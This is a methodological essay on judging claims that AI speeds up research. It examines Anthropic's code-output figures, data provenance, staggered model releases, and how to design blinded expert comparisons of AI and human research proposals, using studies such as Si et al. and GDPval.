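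But Anthropic does not describe the baseline consistently. Elsewhere in the same article, it compares output with the average for 2021 to 2025, which includes the first year of the rise. If output was 1 in each of the first four years and 1.75 in 2025, that average is 1.15, and eight times that average is 9.2 times the 2024 level. The difference is modest here, but it could be large for a company whose output had grown steadily.

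The average also depends on who is counted. Kwa points out that Anthropic divides by "active contributors", meaning everyone who wrote any merged code in the previous twelve months. Suppose 50 engineers merge 100 lines a day each, and 50 occasional contributors merge 4 lines each. The average is 52. If the occasional contributors stop and drop out of the count a year later, the average rises to 100, although nobody is writing more. If salespeople start writing small programs with Claude, the average falls. Kwa thinks it unlikely that the denominator has shrunk much, and Anthropic could remove the doubt by publishing the figure for people who were there throughout.

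AI may also use more lines to do the same job. Kwa looked at ten developers in METR's early-2025 trial who had finished tasks both with and without AI allowed. They added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when it was allowed (a 95% interval). With a central estimate of 1.83, Anthropic's figure becomes

8 / 1.83 ≈ 4.4.

The ends of the interval give 6.6 and 3.1. Kwa calls the central estimate "sketchy", and it comes from much older models. Some of the extra lines may also have been useful tests, in which case dividing by 1.83 removes real work.

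Some evidence suggests that wordier code explains only part of the rise. Anthropic's output per person was 2.5 times the baseline in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. Kwa argues that AI was already writing most of the code when output was 2.5 times the baseline, and that newer models are not much wordier. If so, the later 3.2-fold increase came mostly from writing more code rather than wordier code. But Kwa concedes that engineers who no longer have time to read the code may let it get longer than necessary.

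Anthropic could measure this directly by taking a sample of changes that people wrote by hand in 2024, having a current agent make the same changes, and comparing the lengths of versions that pass the same tests.

The code figures can also be checked against each other. Claude wrote more than 80% of merged code in May, so up to 20% came from elsewhere. If engineers wrote all of that themselves, each would still produce up to 1.6 times the old amount without Claude (20% of the eightfold total), which would be odd if they now spend their time directing agents. Anthropic gives a likelier explanation in a footnote, which says that its method misses some of Claude's code and that the remainder includes files that other software generated automatically.

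Together, the records make it likely that Anthropic's engineers each produce several times as much working code as in 2024. The records don't measure the code's value, so economic models that convert code into research output need further assumptions about it. Records of quality would help, such as the share of new lines that engineers delete within three months or the number of changes they have to reverse. The time from first draft to release would also help, since Anthropic says that human review has become a bottleneck.

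### Following up individual claims

Totals can be checked without examining individual successes, but the most striking claims are usually about one piece of work. On inspection, the contribution can turn out to be smaller than claimed, as happened with early reports that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions.

Another of Anthropic's examples would be easy to follow up. A routine upgrade had started to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computing cluster with little explanation, and in about two hours Claude found the debugging setting that caused the crashes, reproduced the problem and confirmed a fix. Anthropic says such work usually takes two to three days, which implies a speed-up of 8 to 12 times if a day is eight hours.

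An evaluator would first check the session log to see when the work started, what hints the engineer gave and whether colleagues were investigating at the same time, then check that the crashes stopped. The best evidence for testing the estimate of two to three days is how long similar crashes took to fix before the company had agents. If ten of them took a median of eight hours, the speed-up was fourfold. If this was the easiest crash of the year to diagnose, that figure is too high.

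A company could draw thirty claims at random from all those reported, including claims that AI made no difference or wasted time, and have someone who did not do the work check them. Checking only the impressive successes would bias the results.

Some claims also need time, because a count made on the day of release can include work that is later withdrawn. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released a large set of mathematical results from an internal model. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts, after a sign error undermined an argument and the work that depended on it, and revised fourteen others. The Rundown AI took these numbers from OpenAI's public revision history, which is a good practice to copy.

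### Making sure the data exist

All of these checks assume that the records are genuine. In November 2024, Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student at MIT, posted a paper about the introduction of AI at a materials science laboratory. He reported large gains in productivity and discovery, and lower satisfaction among the scientists. Futurism reported that *Nature* and *The Wall Street Journal* covered the paper, and that the economists David Autor and Daron Acemoglu praised it.

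On May 16, 2025, after an internal review, MIT announced that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" or in the truth of the research, and said the paper should be withdrawn. An editor's note in Quanta Magazine's *What Happens When AI Starts To Ask the Questions?* (2025) quotes the statement. MIT did not publish the findings of its review, so outsiders do not know exactly what went wrong.

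The paper appeared to have a randomised comparison in a real laboratory and records of what scientists produced, which most evidence on AI and research lacks. The problem was where the data came from, so a more careful statistical analysis would not have helped readers. Someone who knew computational materials science raised the doubts that led to the review.

A reader should ask whether the organisation said to have supplied a study's data has confirmed doing so, and whether anyone besides the author has opened the original files. It is also worth tracing a few randomly chosen entries to independent records, such as code changes or patent applications. An expert in the field can check whether the totals are plausible, for instance whether a company of that size would employ so many people in that kind of work.

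AI companies rarely let outsiders check claims against internal records, so METR's assessment of Anthropic in autumn 2026 was unusual. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes how a small METR team spent 11 weeks reviewing internal performance data, computing power, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed roughly 15 employees. METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or its unreleased models. But records are much harder to invent when they have to agree with one another and with what the employees say.

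Access to the records did not settle how to interpret them. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration in Anthropic's models to AI assistance, and was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain it. But the estimate of the acceleration fell from about twofold to 1.4-fold when METR included models from other companies. METR writes that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were very unsure how to combine it. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says it now plans to let evaluators from several organisations work inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams.

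### Whether a 14-day wait could serve as a comparison

In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company would try waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research, which is research meant to make AI more able. This will create a known period in which a model exists but certain researchers are not using it, which records normally lack.

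Comparing the researchers' output before and after day 14 would be weak evidence. They all get the model on that day, so a deadline or a new batch of chips in the same week would look like an effect of the model. They know the date in advance and may put off tasks that suit the new model, which would lower output before day 14 and raise it afterwards.

The comparison improves if other teams, such as safety teams, are allowed to use the model from the first day. Suppose that during the 14 days, experiments per person rise by 30% in those teams and by 10% in the capabilities teams. The gain from the new model would be about 18% (1.30/1.10 ≈ 1.18), assuming both groups would otherwise have changed at the same rate.

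Two weeks is very short, though. If each group had 20 teams and each team's two-week total varied by 30% for unrelated reasons, the 95% interval for the difference would be about 26 percentage points either way. The company could detect a very large gain but not one of 18%. Combining several model releases would narrow the interval.

Researchers would also switch to other work. When OpenAI restricted its Astra model on August 7 for security reasons, the computing power that certain training work used for Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the following week. Computing power for other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the drop. Total activity may therefore barely change during a wait, even if the new model is very useful for the work that people have postponed. Tracking a list of tasks chosen before the wait begins would be more informative.

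Making capabilities teams wait for a new release could measure only what that release adds, as with any staggered introduction, so it cannot test a claim like Anthropic's 4x. Anthropic could make this smaller measurement convincing by randomly assigning some teams to wait 14 days and others 28.

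## Setting up a blind comparison of AI and human research

Trials and records mostly measure how much work people finish and how fast. To find out whether an AI's research is as good as a person's, evaluators usually show experts both without saying which is which. The result can mislead even when the raters are honest, because the evaluators choose beforehand whose work to compare, which AI outputs to include and how heavily to edit them.

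### The 2024 study of research ideas

The best-known comparison of this kind is *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024), a Stanford study of project proposals. Most earlier tests of AI research ideas had relied on a few reviewers, very short descriptions or an AI judge. Si and colleagues spent a year on their study and recruited 104 researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the part of computer science that deals with human language. Forty-nine of them wrote one idea each, and 79 reviewed ideas. The 24 who did both never reviewed their own ideas.

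All the ideas were about prompting, or changing a language model's instructions to get better results. Such projects take few resources, and Si and colleagues wanted researchers to carry them out later. When researchers did, the AI ideas were no longer rated above the human ideas.

Reviewers scored 49 ideas in each of three conditions. One condition used human ideas. For the other two, an AI agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated a large pool of ideas. An automatic ranker picked the best ideas for one of these conditions, and the study's first author picked them for the other.

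| Average score (1 to 10) | Human ideas (119 reviews) | AI ideas picked by AI (109 reviews) | AI ideas picked by a person (109 reviews) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.84 | 5.64* | 5.81* |
| Excitement | 4.55 | 5.19* | 5.46* |
| Feasibility | 6.61 | 6.34 | 6.44 |
| Expected effectiveness | 5.13 | 5.47 | 5.55 |
| Overall | 4.68 | 4.85 | 5.34* |

An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference from the human ideas when every review counts separately. There were 298 reviews in all, but the columns add up to more, presumably because 17 ideas were in both AI conditions.

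The AI's lead in novelty is 0.8 points, a little under half a standard deviation. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, the novelty score in a random review of an AI idea is higher than in a random review of a human idea about 62% of the time. The AI's ideas scored slightly lower on feasibility, but the difference could easily be due to chance. When the AI picked its own ideas, their overall score was not significantly higher than that of the human ideas. The study therefore supports the claim that the AI's ideas are more novel, but not that they are better.

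### Choosing the human work

A claim that AI beats experts depends on which experts took part and how hard they tried. The idea writers in the Stanford study were mostly PhD students, with an average of 12 papers each. They received $300 for an idea, with a $1,000 bonus for the five best. They had ten days and spent an average of 5.5 hours. Of the 49 writers, 37 came up with their idea on the spot, and on average they placed it in the top 43% of the ideas they had worked on. The study therefore compared AI ideas with typical ideas that doctoral students wrote to a deadline, rather than with their best ideas.

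The same design is common outside research. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's test of professional work, compared AI models with people from 44 occupations who had 14 years of experience on average. The tasks came from these people's own jobs and took them about seven hours each. Their work is a demanding standard for the models, but they also had an advantage, because each person had set the task they completed and knew exactly what the request meant.

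A physics study shows how much can depend on individual effort. In *AI’s Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II*, Liu, Krishnaraj and colleagues compared human and AI plans for eight real projects. For each, a graduate student or postdoc who worked on the topic wrote a one-page plan, and three AI assistants wrote plans from the same title, background and goal. Four human reviewers gave the human plans an average of 3.52 out of 5 and the AI plans 3.51.

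Despite this near-tie, the results differed widely between projects. The reviewers preferred the human plan in five of the eight, but one human plan, on gravitational waves, scored only 2.4. The AI's lead was largest where the human plan was weakest, with a correlation of −0.95 between the lead and the human score. Some of that correlation is automatic, because the lead is the AI's score minus the human's. Still, with only eight people, one person rushing their plan can noticeably change the average.

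Evaluators should pay writers an hourly rate that suits their expertise, record the time they spend, and ask them how the piece compares with their other work. Evaluators can also compare the AI's work with human work of known quality, as Si and colleagues planned to do by comparing AI ideas with papers accepted at a leading NLP conference.

### Matching topics and picking the AI outputs

If people and AI choose their own topics, raters may judge the topics instead of the research. For example, an AI might favour safe subjects that reviewers find dull. Si and colleagues prevented this by giving writers a list of seven topics, including factual accuracy and computer programming. Each writer picked one, and the agent then produced an idea on the same topic. Eleven people chose factual accuracy, so the AI also produced eleven ideas on it. Liu and colleagues fixed the whole project, which made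 the match closer but meant their study can't test who has better ideas for projects.

The evaluators must also decide who chooses among the AI's outputs. The Stanford agent wrote 4,000 ideas per topic, of which only about 200 were distinct. The 49 ideas reviewers saw were therefore the ranker's top 3% or 4% of roughly 1,400 distinct ideas across all topics, while the human writers placed their own ideas in the top 43%.

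Selection can produce a large lead by itself. Suppose AI and human ideas are equally good on average and vary equally in quality. If a perfect judge picks the best of four AI ideas, that idea will beat a single human idea 80% of the time, because each of the five ideas is equally likely to be the best. Real pickers are much less accurate. The Stanford ranker's method matched reviewers' judgments of which ideas were strong or weak only 53% of the time, barely better than chance.

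An AI can fairly be allowed to write thousands of ideas and rank them if the product works that way in use. If a person picks the ideas, the result reflects the work of both the person and the AI. In the study by Si and colleagues, the human-picked AI ideas scored higher than the AI-picked ones on all five measures, and only the human-picked ones scored significantly higher than human ideas overall. The person who picked them had also expected the AI to win, while the two co-authors expected no difference. Disclosing this, as the study does, is good practice, but someone with no stake in the result should do the picking.

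The simplest rule is to fix the number of outputs in advance and give all of them to the graders. For GDPval, each model did each task three times, and graders saw every attempt. Liu and colleagues used each assistant's first answer unedited.

Evaluators also need to name the whole system, including any search tools. In Asai, He and colleagues' *OpenScholar* study of literature reviews (2024), experts preferred answers from OpenAI's GPT-4o to expert-written ones 70% of the time when it worked with a system for finding papers, but only 32% of the time when it worked alone.

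### A common format

Reviewers can prefer polished slides even when the analysis in them is weaker. Si and colleagues gave people and AI the same example proposal and the same template, with headings for the problem, motivation, method, experiment plan, worked examples and a fallback plan. Sharing the template and example makes it harder to guess the source from the layout, and ensures that nobody loses because they didn't know how much detail to give.

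GDPval allows different formats, since making a good spreadsheet or slide deck is part of the job. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4.1 had a win rate of 14% on plain text but 46% on PDFs. Appearance may explain some of this gap, but Patwardhan and colleagues warn that plain-text tasks tend to come from different occupations, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of format alone.

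GDPval found that GPT-5's win rate rose by 5 percentage points when the model was told to check its files thoroughly, mostly for layout problems. Anyone comparing research should decide beforehand whether such an improvement ought to count. It probably should when judging a finished report, but it should not when judging the merit of an idea.

### Style normalisation and what it can remove

People and AI write differently, even in a common template. Style normalisation means rewriting every item in one format and tone. Si and colleagues had a language model do this and told it to change only wording and formatting. In a small test afterwards, experts who tried to tell AI ideas from human ones were right 50% of the time, the rate expected from guessing.

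The rewriting may not have removed every clue to an idea's source. The AI ideas averaged 1,186 words and the human ideas 902, and a rewrite that changes only wording would leave most of that difference in place. Longer proposals may simply have impressed reviewers more.

Normalisation can also remove real differences in quality. A researcher who explains a difficult method clearly has often understood it better than one who doesn't, and a rewrite can make both explanations read equally well. It might make a vague step sound confident, or reduce a careful "this will probably fail if the data are sparse" to a routine caveat. Reviewers of the Stanford study complained that some AI ideas were vague about how to carry them out, so some vagueness survived the rewrite. The study's first author also read every rewritten human proposal to confirm that nothing had been lost. A second reader who did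 not know the study's purpose could have checked both the human and AI proposals for anything the rewrite had added.

Liu and colleagues used a lighter method, asking ChatGPT to correct typos and grammar in the human plans with minimal changes. This preserved the scientists' voice, but reviewers could still often tell who had written each plan.

Fiction provides some evidence of how much style can matter. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) compared passages by trained writers and by AI, before and after the AI was trained further on high-quality books. The further training shifted expert judges' preferences about writing quality towards the AI by 45 percentage points, but lay judges' by only 13. One possible reason is that it removed clichés and overwritten phrases that experts had used to recognise AI text. But clichés are also bad writing, so the experts may have been marking them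 down on merit.

Evaluators can measure how normalisation affects scores by having separate raters score a sample of items in their original form. If human work scores 5.5 and AI work 5.6 in the original form, but 5.0 and 5.6 after rewriting, then rewriting created most of the AI's 0.6-point lead by lowering the human scores. The comparison also reflects the effect of knowing the source if raters can recognise the AI work in the originals, so evaluators should publish both sets of scores.

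### Order and assignment

Raters may favour whichever proposal they read first. If they choose the first of two equally good proposals 55% of the time, always showing the AI's proposal first would give the AI a 55% preference rate even when its proposals are no better. Showing the AI's proposal first in a randomly chosen half of the comparisons, and the human's first in the rest, cancels out this bias.

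Evaluators should also keep reviewers from working out how many items came from AI. In the physics study, each project had one human plan and three AI plans. Nobody told the reviewers this ratio, but one of them guessed "AI" for a plan because they had "already selected two humans". Si and colleagues reduced the problem by randomly assigning each reviewer two to seven ideas from topics the reviewer had chosen. Every reviewer received at least one human and one AI idea, and none from their own institution.

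Blinding fails more often when items are shown in pairs. If raters know that one item in each pair is human, they only need to recognise one to identify both. If raters recognise 30% of single items, they will identify the source in about half of all pairs (1 − 0.7² = 51%). Scoring items separately avoids this, but some raters are stricter than others, so the evaluators must correct for the difference.

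### Who should rate

Raters can only judge whether an idea is new if they know the existing work. In the Stanford study, 72 of the 79 reviewers had reviewed for major AI conferences or journals, and in 80 of the 298 reviews they linked to existing papers to argue that an idea was not novel. Raters also need time, because a preference formed in two minutes probably reflects presentation more than content. The Stanford reviewers spent an average of 32 minutes on each review, and GDPval's graders took over an hour per comparison.

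Even careful experts disagree about ideas. Si and colleagues randomly split each idea's reviewers into two halves and checked whether the halves agreed on which ideas were in the top or bottom quarter. The halves agreed 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Agreement on the same measure is 66% and 72% for full papers at two large AI conferences, where reviewers can see experimental results. A single review of an idea is therefore very weak evidence, although the average of a hundred reviews can still be informative.

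Raters should have no stake in the result. The four reviewers in the physics study had also co-written the paper, so they knew its purpose. In the Stanford study, the 24 people who both wrote and reviewed ideas were competing for bonuses that depended on the scores. They therefore had a small incentive to mark down rival human ideas, but could act on it only if they recognised which ideas were human.

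AI judges are cheap, but they can have their own biases. Liu and colleagues had two recent models, Claude Opus 4.8 and ChatGPT Pro 5.5, score the 32 plans. Human reviewers had scored AI and human plans equally, but both models scored the AI plans almost a point higher. Both also identified the source of all 32 plans, so the comparison was not blind for them. They favoured AI plans generally, not just those from their own company's model.

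AI judges also show only modest agreement with human experts. In *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), which measures the economic value of AI work on GDPval tasks, the AI judge agreed with human experts in 23 of 32 comparisons (72%, with an interval of about 56% to 87%). Even an AI judge that agrees with people as often as they agree with one another can be consistently wrong in one direction, whereas the errors of many independent people partly cancel out.

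### The question and the ties

Reviewers in the Stanford study gave separate scores for novelty, excitement, feasibility, expected effectiveness and overall quality. Their overall scores correlated at 0.85 with excitement and only 0.10 with feasibility. If Si and colleagues had asked only which idea was better, they would mostly have learned which was more exciting. A question tied to a decision, such as "Which of these projects would you spend the next three months on?", is clearer.

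Patwardhan and colleagues asked graders which piece of work better fulfilled the request, but their choices don't show how much better it was. When other experts examined a set of tasks that GPT-5 had lost, they most often called its work acceptable but weaker than the human's. They rated about 29% of it as bad or worse, including about 3% as catastrophic, meaning that using it would be harmful or dangerously wrong. A laboratory could tolerate many narrow losses but few catastrophic ones, so raters should also record how much better the preferred work is and note any serious errors.

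The treatment of ties can change the headline. If raters prefer the AI in 40 of 100 comparisons, prefer the human in 35 and call 25 a tie, the result could be any of these:

- The AI wins 40% of the time.
- The AI wins or ties 65% of the time.
- The AI wins 53% of the comparisons that had a winner.

The human work also wins or ties 60% of the time, so either could be described as matching or beating the other in most comparisons. Publishing the numbers of wins, ties and losses separately prevents this.

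OpenAI's headline GDPval figures count wins and ties together. The best model in the original paper, Claude Opus 4.1, reached 47.6%. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* then reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2, and *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) reported 84.9% for GPT-5.5. This is rapid progress. Graders preferred the human's work in only about 15% of comparisons with GPT-5.5, but because the 84.9% includes ties, it doesn't show how often they preferred the AI's.

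It can be unclear whether a reported win rate includes ties. Patwardhan and colleagues define GPT-5's 39.0% as how often graders rated its work *better* than the human's, while the GPT-5.2 announcement lists GPT-5 at 38.8% for wins *or ties*. Unless ties were very rare, one of these descriptions is probably wrong.

### Registering the plan in advance

Evaluators who make these choices after seeing the data can pick the ones that favour their result. In the Stanford study, five measures and two AI conditions gave ten comparisons with the human ideas. If there were no real differences and the comparisons were independent, there would be a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) that at least one looked significant at the usual 5% level. Si and colleagues applied a Bonferroni correction, which requires stronger evidence from each comparison as the number of comparisons increases.

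Advance registration means publishing a dated plan before collecting the data. The plan should name the main question, the rule for ties, the numbers of items and raters, the reasons for excluding a rating and the analysis method. Si and colleagues did this for their planned comparison of AI ideas with conference papers. They generated and stored the AI ideas in July 2024, before the conference announced its accepted papers in October, so they could not choose ideas that resembled the accepted papers.

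### How much the ratings are worth

Several people usually rate each item, and their ratings are not independent. Suppose 3 raters judge each of 60 pairs of proposals, and they prefer the AI's proposal in 60% of the 180 judgements. If the judgements were independent, the 95% interval would run from 53% to 67%, and the AI would be clearly ahead.

But raters of the same pair are looking at the same two proposals, so they tend to agree. With a correlation of 0.4 between their answers, the variance is larger by the same factor that applies when one person does several tasks in a trial:

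1 + (3 − 1) × 0.4 = 1.8

The 180 judgements are worth 180/1.8 = 100 independent ones, and the interval widens to 50% to 70%. The AI's lead is now borderline.

A correlation of 0.4 between two raters' preferences on the same pair is realistic. If raters are evenly split overall, two people who rate the same pair agree with probability 0.5 + 0.5ρ, where ρ is the correlation. GDPval's human graders agreed 71% of the time, which implies a ρ of 0.42 if ties are ignored.

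Each additional rater per pair helps less than the last. With 60 pairs and a correlation of 0.4, even an unlimited number of raters would provide the equivalent of only 60/0.4 = 150 independent judgements. Spreading the original 180 judgements across 180 different pairs would provide 180. Adding pairs is therefore usually better, as long as some have two or more raters so that the evaluators can measure agreement. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true preference rate of 60%, a study needs about 196 independent judgements. With three raters per pair, it needs 353 judgements, or about 118 pairs.

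In GDPval, graders made nine comparisons per model on each of 220 tasks. If all 1,980 comparisons for a model are treated as independent, the margin of error is about 2 percentage points. If comparisons on the same task have a correlation of 0.4, the 1,980 are equivalent to about 470 independent comparisons, and the margin rises to 4.5 points. A difference of two or three points between models could then easily be due to chance.

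Items in the same group can also resemble one another. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) compared AI and human imitations of 30 authors, with 72 judgements per author. The share of judgements that favoured the AI's style ranged from 18% for Tony Tulathimutte to 98% for Roxane Gay. With 72 independent judgements, chance would usually move a rate by no more than about 12 points. The AI was ahead on style for 29 of the 30 authors, so a study of only a few of them would almost always have favoured it. The size of its lead, however, could have varied widely. Research topics may vary as much, so a result from five topics is much less certain than you would expect from the number of ratings.

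Si and colleagues dealt with the problem by testing their result in three ways:

- **By review.** Each of the 119 human and 109 AI reviews counted separately. The AI-picked ideas led by 0.80 points on novelty, with an interval of about 0.34 to 1.26.
- **By idea.** The scores for each idea were averaged first, leaving 49 ideas per condition. The lead was 0.76, with an interval of about 0.23 to 1.29.
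- **By reviewer.** Each of 70 reviewers was compared only with themselves, which removes differences in strictness. On average, they scored AI ideas 0.94 points higher than human ones.

The lead in novelty was significant whether the unit of analysis was the review, the reviewer or the idea. The human-picked AI ideas' lead in overall score is less secure, because it was significant by review and by reviewer but narrowly missed significance by idea (*p* = 0.06). An evaluator who wants the conclusion to hold for both new ideas and new reviewers can fit a mixed-effects model, which accounts for variation in both. Si and colleagues did so and reached the same conclusion about novelty.

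### Testing whether the blinding held

After raters have finished scoring, evaluators should ask them to guess whether each item came from a person or an AI, allow "unsure" as an answer, and ask for the reason. Bang's blinding index, which medical researchers use to check whether patients in a drug trial have worked out what they are taking, summarises the guesses:

index = (right guesses − wrong guesses) / all answers

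If 55 of 100 answers are right, 25 are wrong and 20 are unsure, the index is (55 − 25)/100 = 0.30. Random guessing would give an index of 0, while 1 means everyone guessed right and −1 means everyone guessed wrong. With 100 independent answers, the interval around 0.30 runs from about 0.13 to 0.47, so these raters did better than chance.

Evaluators should calculate the index separately for AI and human items. If raters call everything AI, the index is 1 for the AI items and −1 for the human ones. The average of 0 correctly indicates that the raters cannot tell the two apart, but it does not show that they believe everything is AI work.

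In the physics study, human reviewers guessed the source of each plan before scoring it, so the guess may have influenced the score. Liu and colleagues had an AI reviewer score the plans before guessing and found little difference, but this is weak evidence about how human reviewers would behave.

Raters need to give reasons for their guesses because a correct guess does not always mean that the blinding failed. Some physicists guessed "AI" because a plan looked "too clean", which is a clue from style. Others guessed "AI" because a plan listed irrelevant methods, which is a judgement of quality that a fair rater ought to make. A rater who thinks AI does excellent work may guess "AI" because a proposal is good. If most correct guesses rest on style, the evaluators should normalise more heavily and repeat the comparison. If they rest on faults in the research, further editing would hide the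 differences in quality that the study is meant to measure.

### How well people recognise AI text

Most people are poor at recognising AI text. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) reviewed 30 recent studies of text, images and voices, and found that accuracy was mostly close to chance. Accuracy averaged 58% for application statements and academic writing. In one of the studies, experienced surgeons who read full-length manuscripts identified the source 54% of the time.

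Experience with AI seems to matter more than knowledge of the subject when identifying AI writing. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, asked people to classify 300 non-fiction articles, half of them written by AI. Four people who rarely or never used AI for writing performed close to chance, though they were nearly as confident as those who did well. The majority vote of five frequent users was wrong on only one of the 300 articles. The frequent users noticed overused words, formulaic structures and vaguely optimistic endings.

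The frequent users still recognised the AI's articles after it had paraphrased them. This may be a reason to run human work through the same rewriting, as Si and colleagues did, since making everything sound like AI is probably easier than making AI sound human. But skill at recognising one model may not carry over to the next. One of the five frequent users caught at least 87% of the articles by earlier models but only 17% of those by OpenAI's newer o1-pro.

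The table converts published accuracy into Bang's index. None of these raters could answer "unsure", so the index is twice the accuracy minus one.

| Raters and material | AI items recognised | Index | Human items recognised | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four people who rarely use AI to write, articles (Russell and colleagues) | 56.7% | 0.13 | 48.3% | −0.03 |
| Five frequent users, articles (Russell and colleagues) | 92.7% | 0.85 | 96.7% | 0.93 |
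| 63 university lecturers, thesis-style excerpts (Ramos) | 57% | 0.14 | 64% | 0.28 |
| Four physicists, project plans (Liu and colleagues) | 79% | 0.58 | 72% | 0.44 |

Russell and colleagues did not test scientific papers. But many scientists now use AI every day, so raters in late 2026 probably resemble the frequent users more than the lecturers. GDPval's graders may also have recognised some models, because the OpenAI models often used em dashes and Grok's name occasionally appeared in its outputs. Patwardhan and colleagues left these clues in place to avoid altering the work.

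Telling raters that some items may come from AI can also help them identify which ones do. In a small study that Ramos reviewed, people who knew that their conversation partner might be an AI were right 85% of the time, compared with 52% for those who did not know. Evaluators may have an ethical duty to tell raters that some items come from AI, but they needn't mention the proportion or ask anyone to guess until the end.

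### What recognition and labels do to ratings

Raters can recognise AI work without marking it down. In *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026), 100 people compared AI answers with real answers from an online platform. They judged the AI answers less human-like in 93.3% of comparisons but still preferred them in 60.4%. They made both judgements on the same screen, so one may have influenced the other. A high blinding index therefore shows that bias was possible, but evaluators need other evidence to estimate its size and direction.

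In *Human Bias in the Face of AI* (2025), Zhu and colleagues found that people could not tell AI text from human text without labels, but strongly favoured text labelled "human", even when the researchers had swapped the labels.

People can rate AI work highly even when they know its source. At a large AI conference, authors and reviewers rated both human reviews of papers and AI reviews that were labeled as AI. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports that the AI reviews scored higher on six of nine criteria, above all for finding technical errors. However, 49% of respondents agreed that the AI had overlooked points a human would probably have caught. Nobody rated the same reviews without labels, so the labels might have raised or lowered these scores.

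An evaluator can measure the effect of labels by showing the same proposals to two random groups of raters, one of which is told that an AI wrote them and the other that a person did. Raters should learn afterwards that some of the labels were false. The difference in scores is the label effect, and together with the blinding index it gives a rough estimate of the bias in the main study:

bias ≈ label effect × average of the two blinding indices

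The average blinding index in the physics study was (0.58 + 0.44)/2 = 0.51. If an AI label lowers scores by 0.4 points, and guessing "AI" affects a rater as much as reading it on a label, then imperfect blinding lowered the AI plans' scores by about 0.51 × 0.4 = 0.2 points relative to the human plans. Human reviewers scored the two almost equally, so the AI plans would have been slightly ahead with perfect blinding. If the label raises scores instead, the human plans would have been slightly ahead.

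## Finding out whether the preferred work is better

Blinded raters can still misjudge a proposal. They may reward an idea for originality when someone has already published it, or expect an experiment to succeed when it won't. A preference is therefore partly a prediction about how the research will turn out, which evaluators can test.

The weakest test is to check whether different raters agree, and a slightly stronger one is to ask the same raters again some weeks later. Raters can pass both and still be mistaken, because these tests measure only how consistent their opinions are. Evaluators can learn something about the work itself by searching it for copied ideas and errors. The strongest test is to carry out the work and look at the results, but it can take months.

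### Agreement between raters

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how well people and AI models judge proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for 45 research questions. Ten safety researchers, with six months to four years of experience, scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four of them scored each proposal, then split into two pairs, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores.

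Before the discussions, researchers in the other pair agreed with a researcher's preference between two proposals only 53% of the time, close to chance. Afterwards, they agreed 49% of the time. Agreement reached 68% only for judgements about which a researcher felt strongly confident after the discussion.

For their final test, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals that a strongly confident researcher had scored at least two points apart. They estimate that other experienced researchers would choose the same proposal in 77% of these pairs. They had to estimate this because the two proposals often answered different questions, and no other researcher had scored both. For each proposal, they drew a score at random from the researchers who had not discussed it with the first researcher, then checked which proposal scored higher.

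These figures limit what any preference rate can show. Suppose one proposal in each pair really is better, and each researcher independently picks it with probability *q*. Two researchers agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

agreement = *q*² + (1 − *q*)².

Agreement of 77% implies a *q* of about 0.87, and agreement of 53% implies about 0.62. So an expert would be wrong about 13% of the time on pairs selected for being clear, and 38% of the time on ordinary ones.

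Now suppose the AI's work is better than the human's in a share *s* of comparisons. Raters will prefer it at a rate of

*p* = *sq* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *q*).

If *q* is 0.62, an AI whose work is always better gets a preference rate of only 62%. A rate of 60% would mean that the AI's work is better in about 91% of comparisons. If *q* is 0.87, the same rate means it is better in about 64%. Raters' random errors pull the preference rate towards 50%, so evaluators should always publish the agreement rate next to it.

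This calculation fails if raters make the same mistakes. If nearly all of them overrate proposals that promise an expensive study with human volunteers, they will agree with one another and still prefer the worse work. So even high agreement can't establish that a preference is correct, though frequent disagreement is a good reason to doubt it.

### AI models as judges

Baig and colleagues also gave the 92 pairs to 19 AI models. Claude Fable 5 did best, matching the researchers' choices 60% of the time. The others were all within the range expected from guessing. Even Fable 5's interval runs from about 50% to 70% if the pairs are independent. It should be wider because the 92 pairs reuse 50 proposals.

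Models released after Fable 5, such as Claude Opus 5, did no better. The lowest score was about 41%, which may just be chance, since coin tosses would usually score between 40% and 60% on 92 pairs.

Some of the models' errors had identifiable causes. Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how directly a proposal answered its research question, despite instructions not to. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 points on the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same one.

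A model can match the experts' scores and still be wrong. The researchers had 90 minutes to score 15 proposals before the discussion, or six minutes each. A reader of the *TASTE* post on LessWrong objected that neither people nor models had the resources to form a considered opinion. A model that disagreed with these hurried judgements may sometimes have judged better than the researchers, but only carrying out the proposals would show this.

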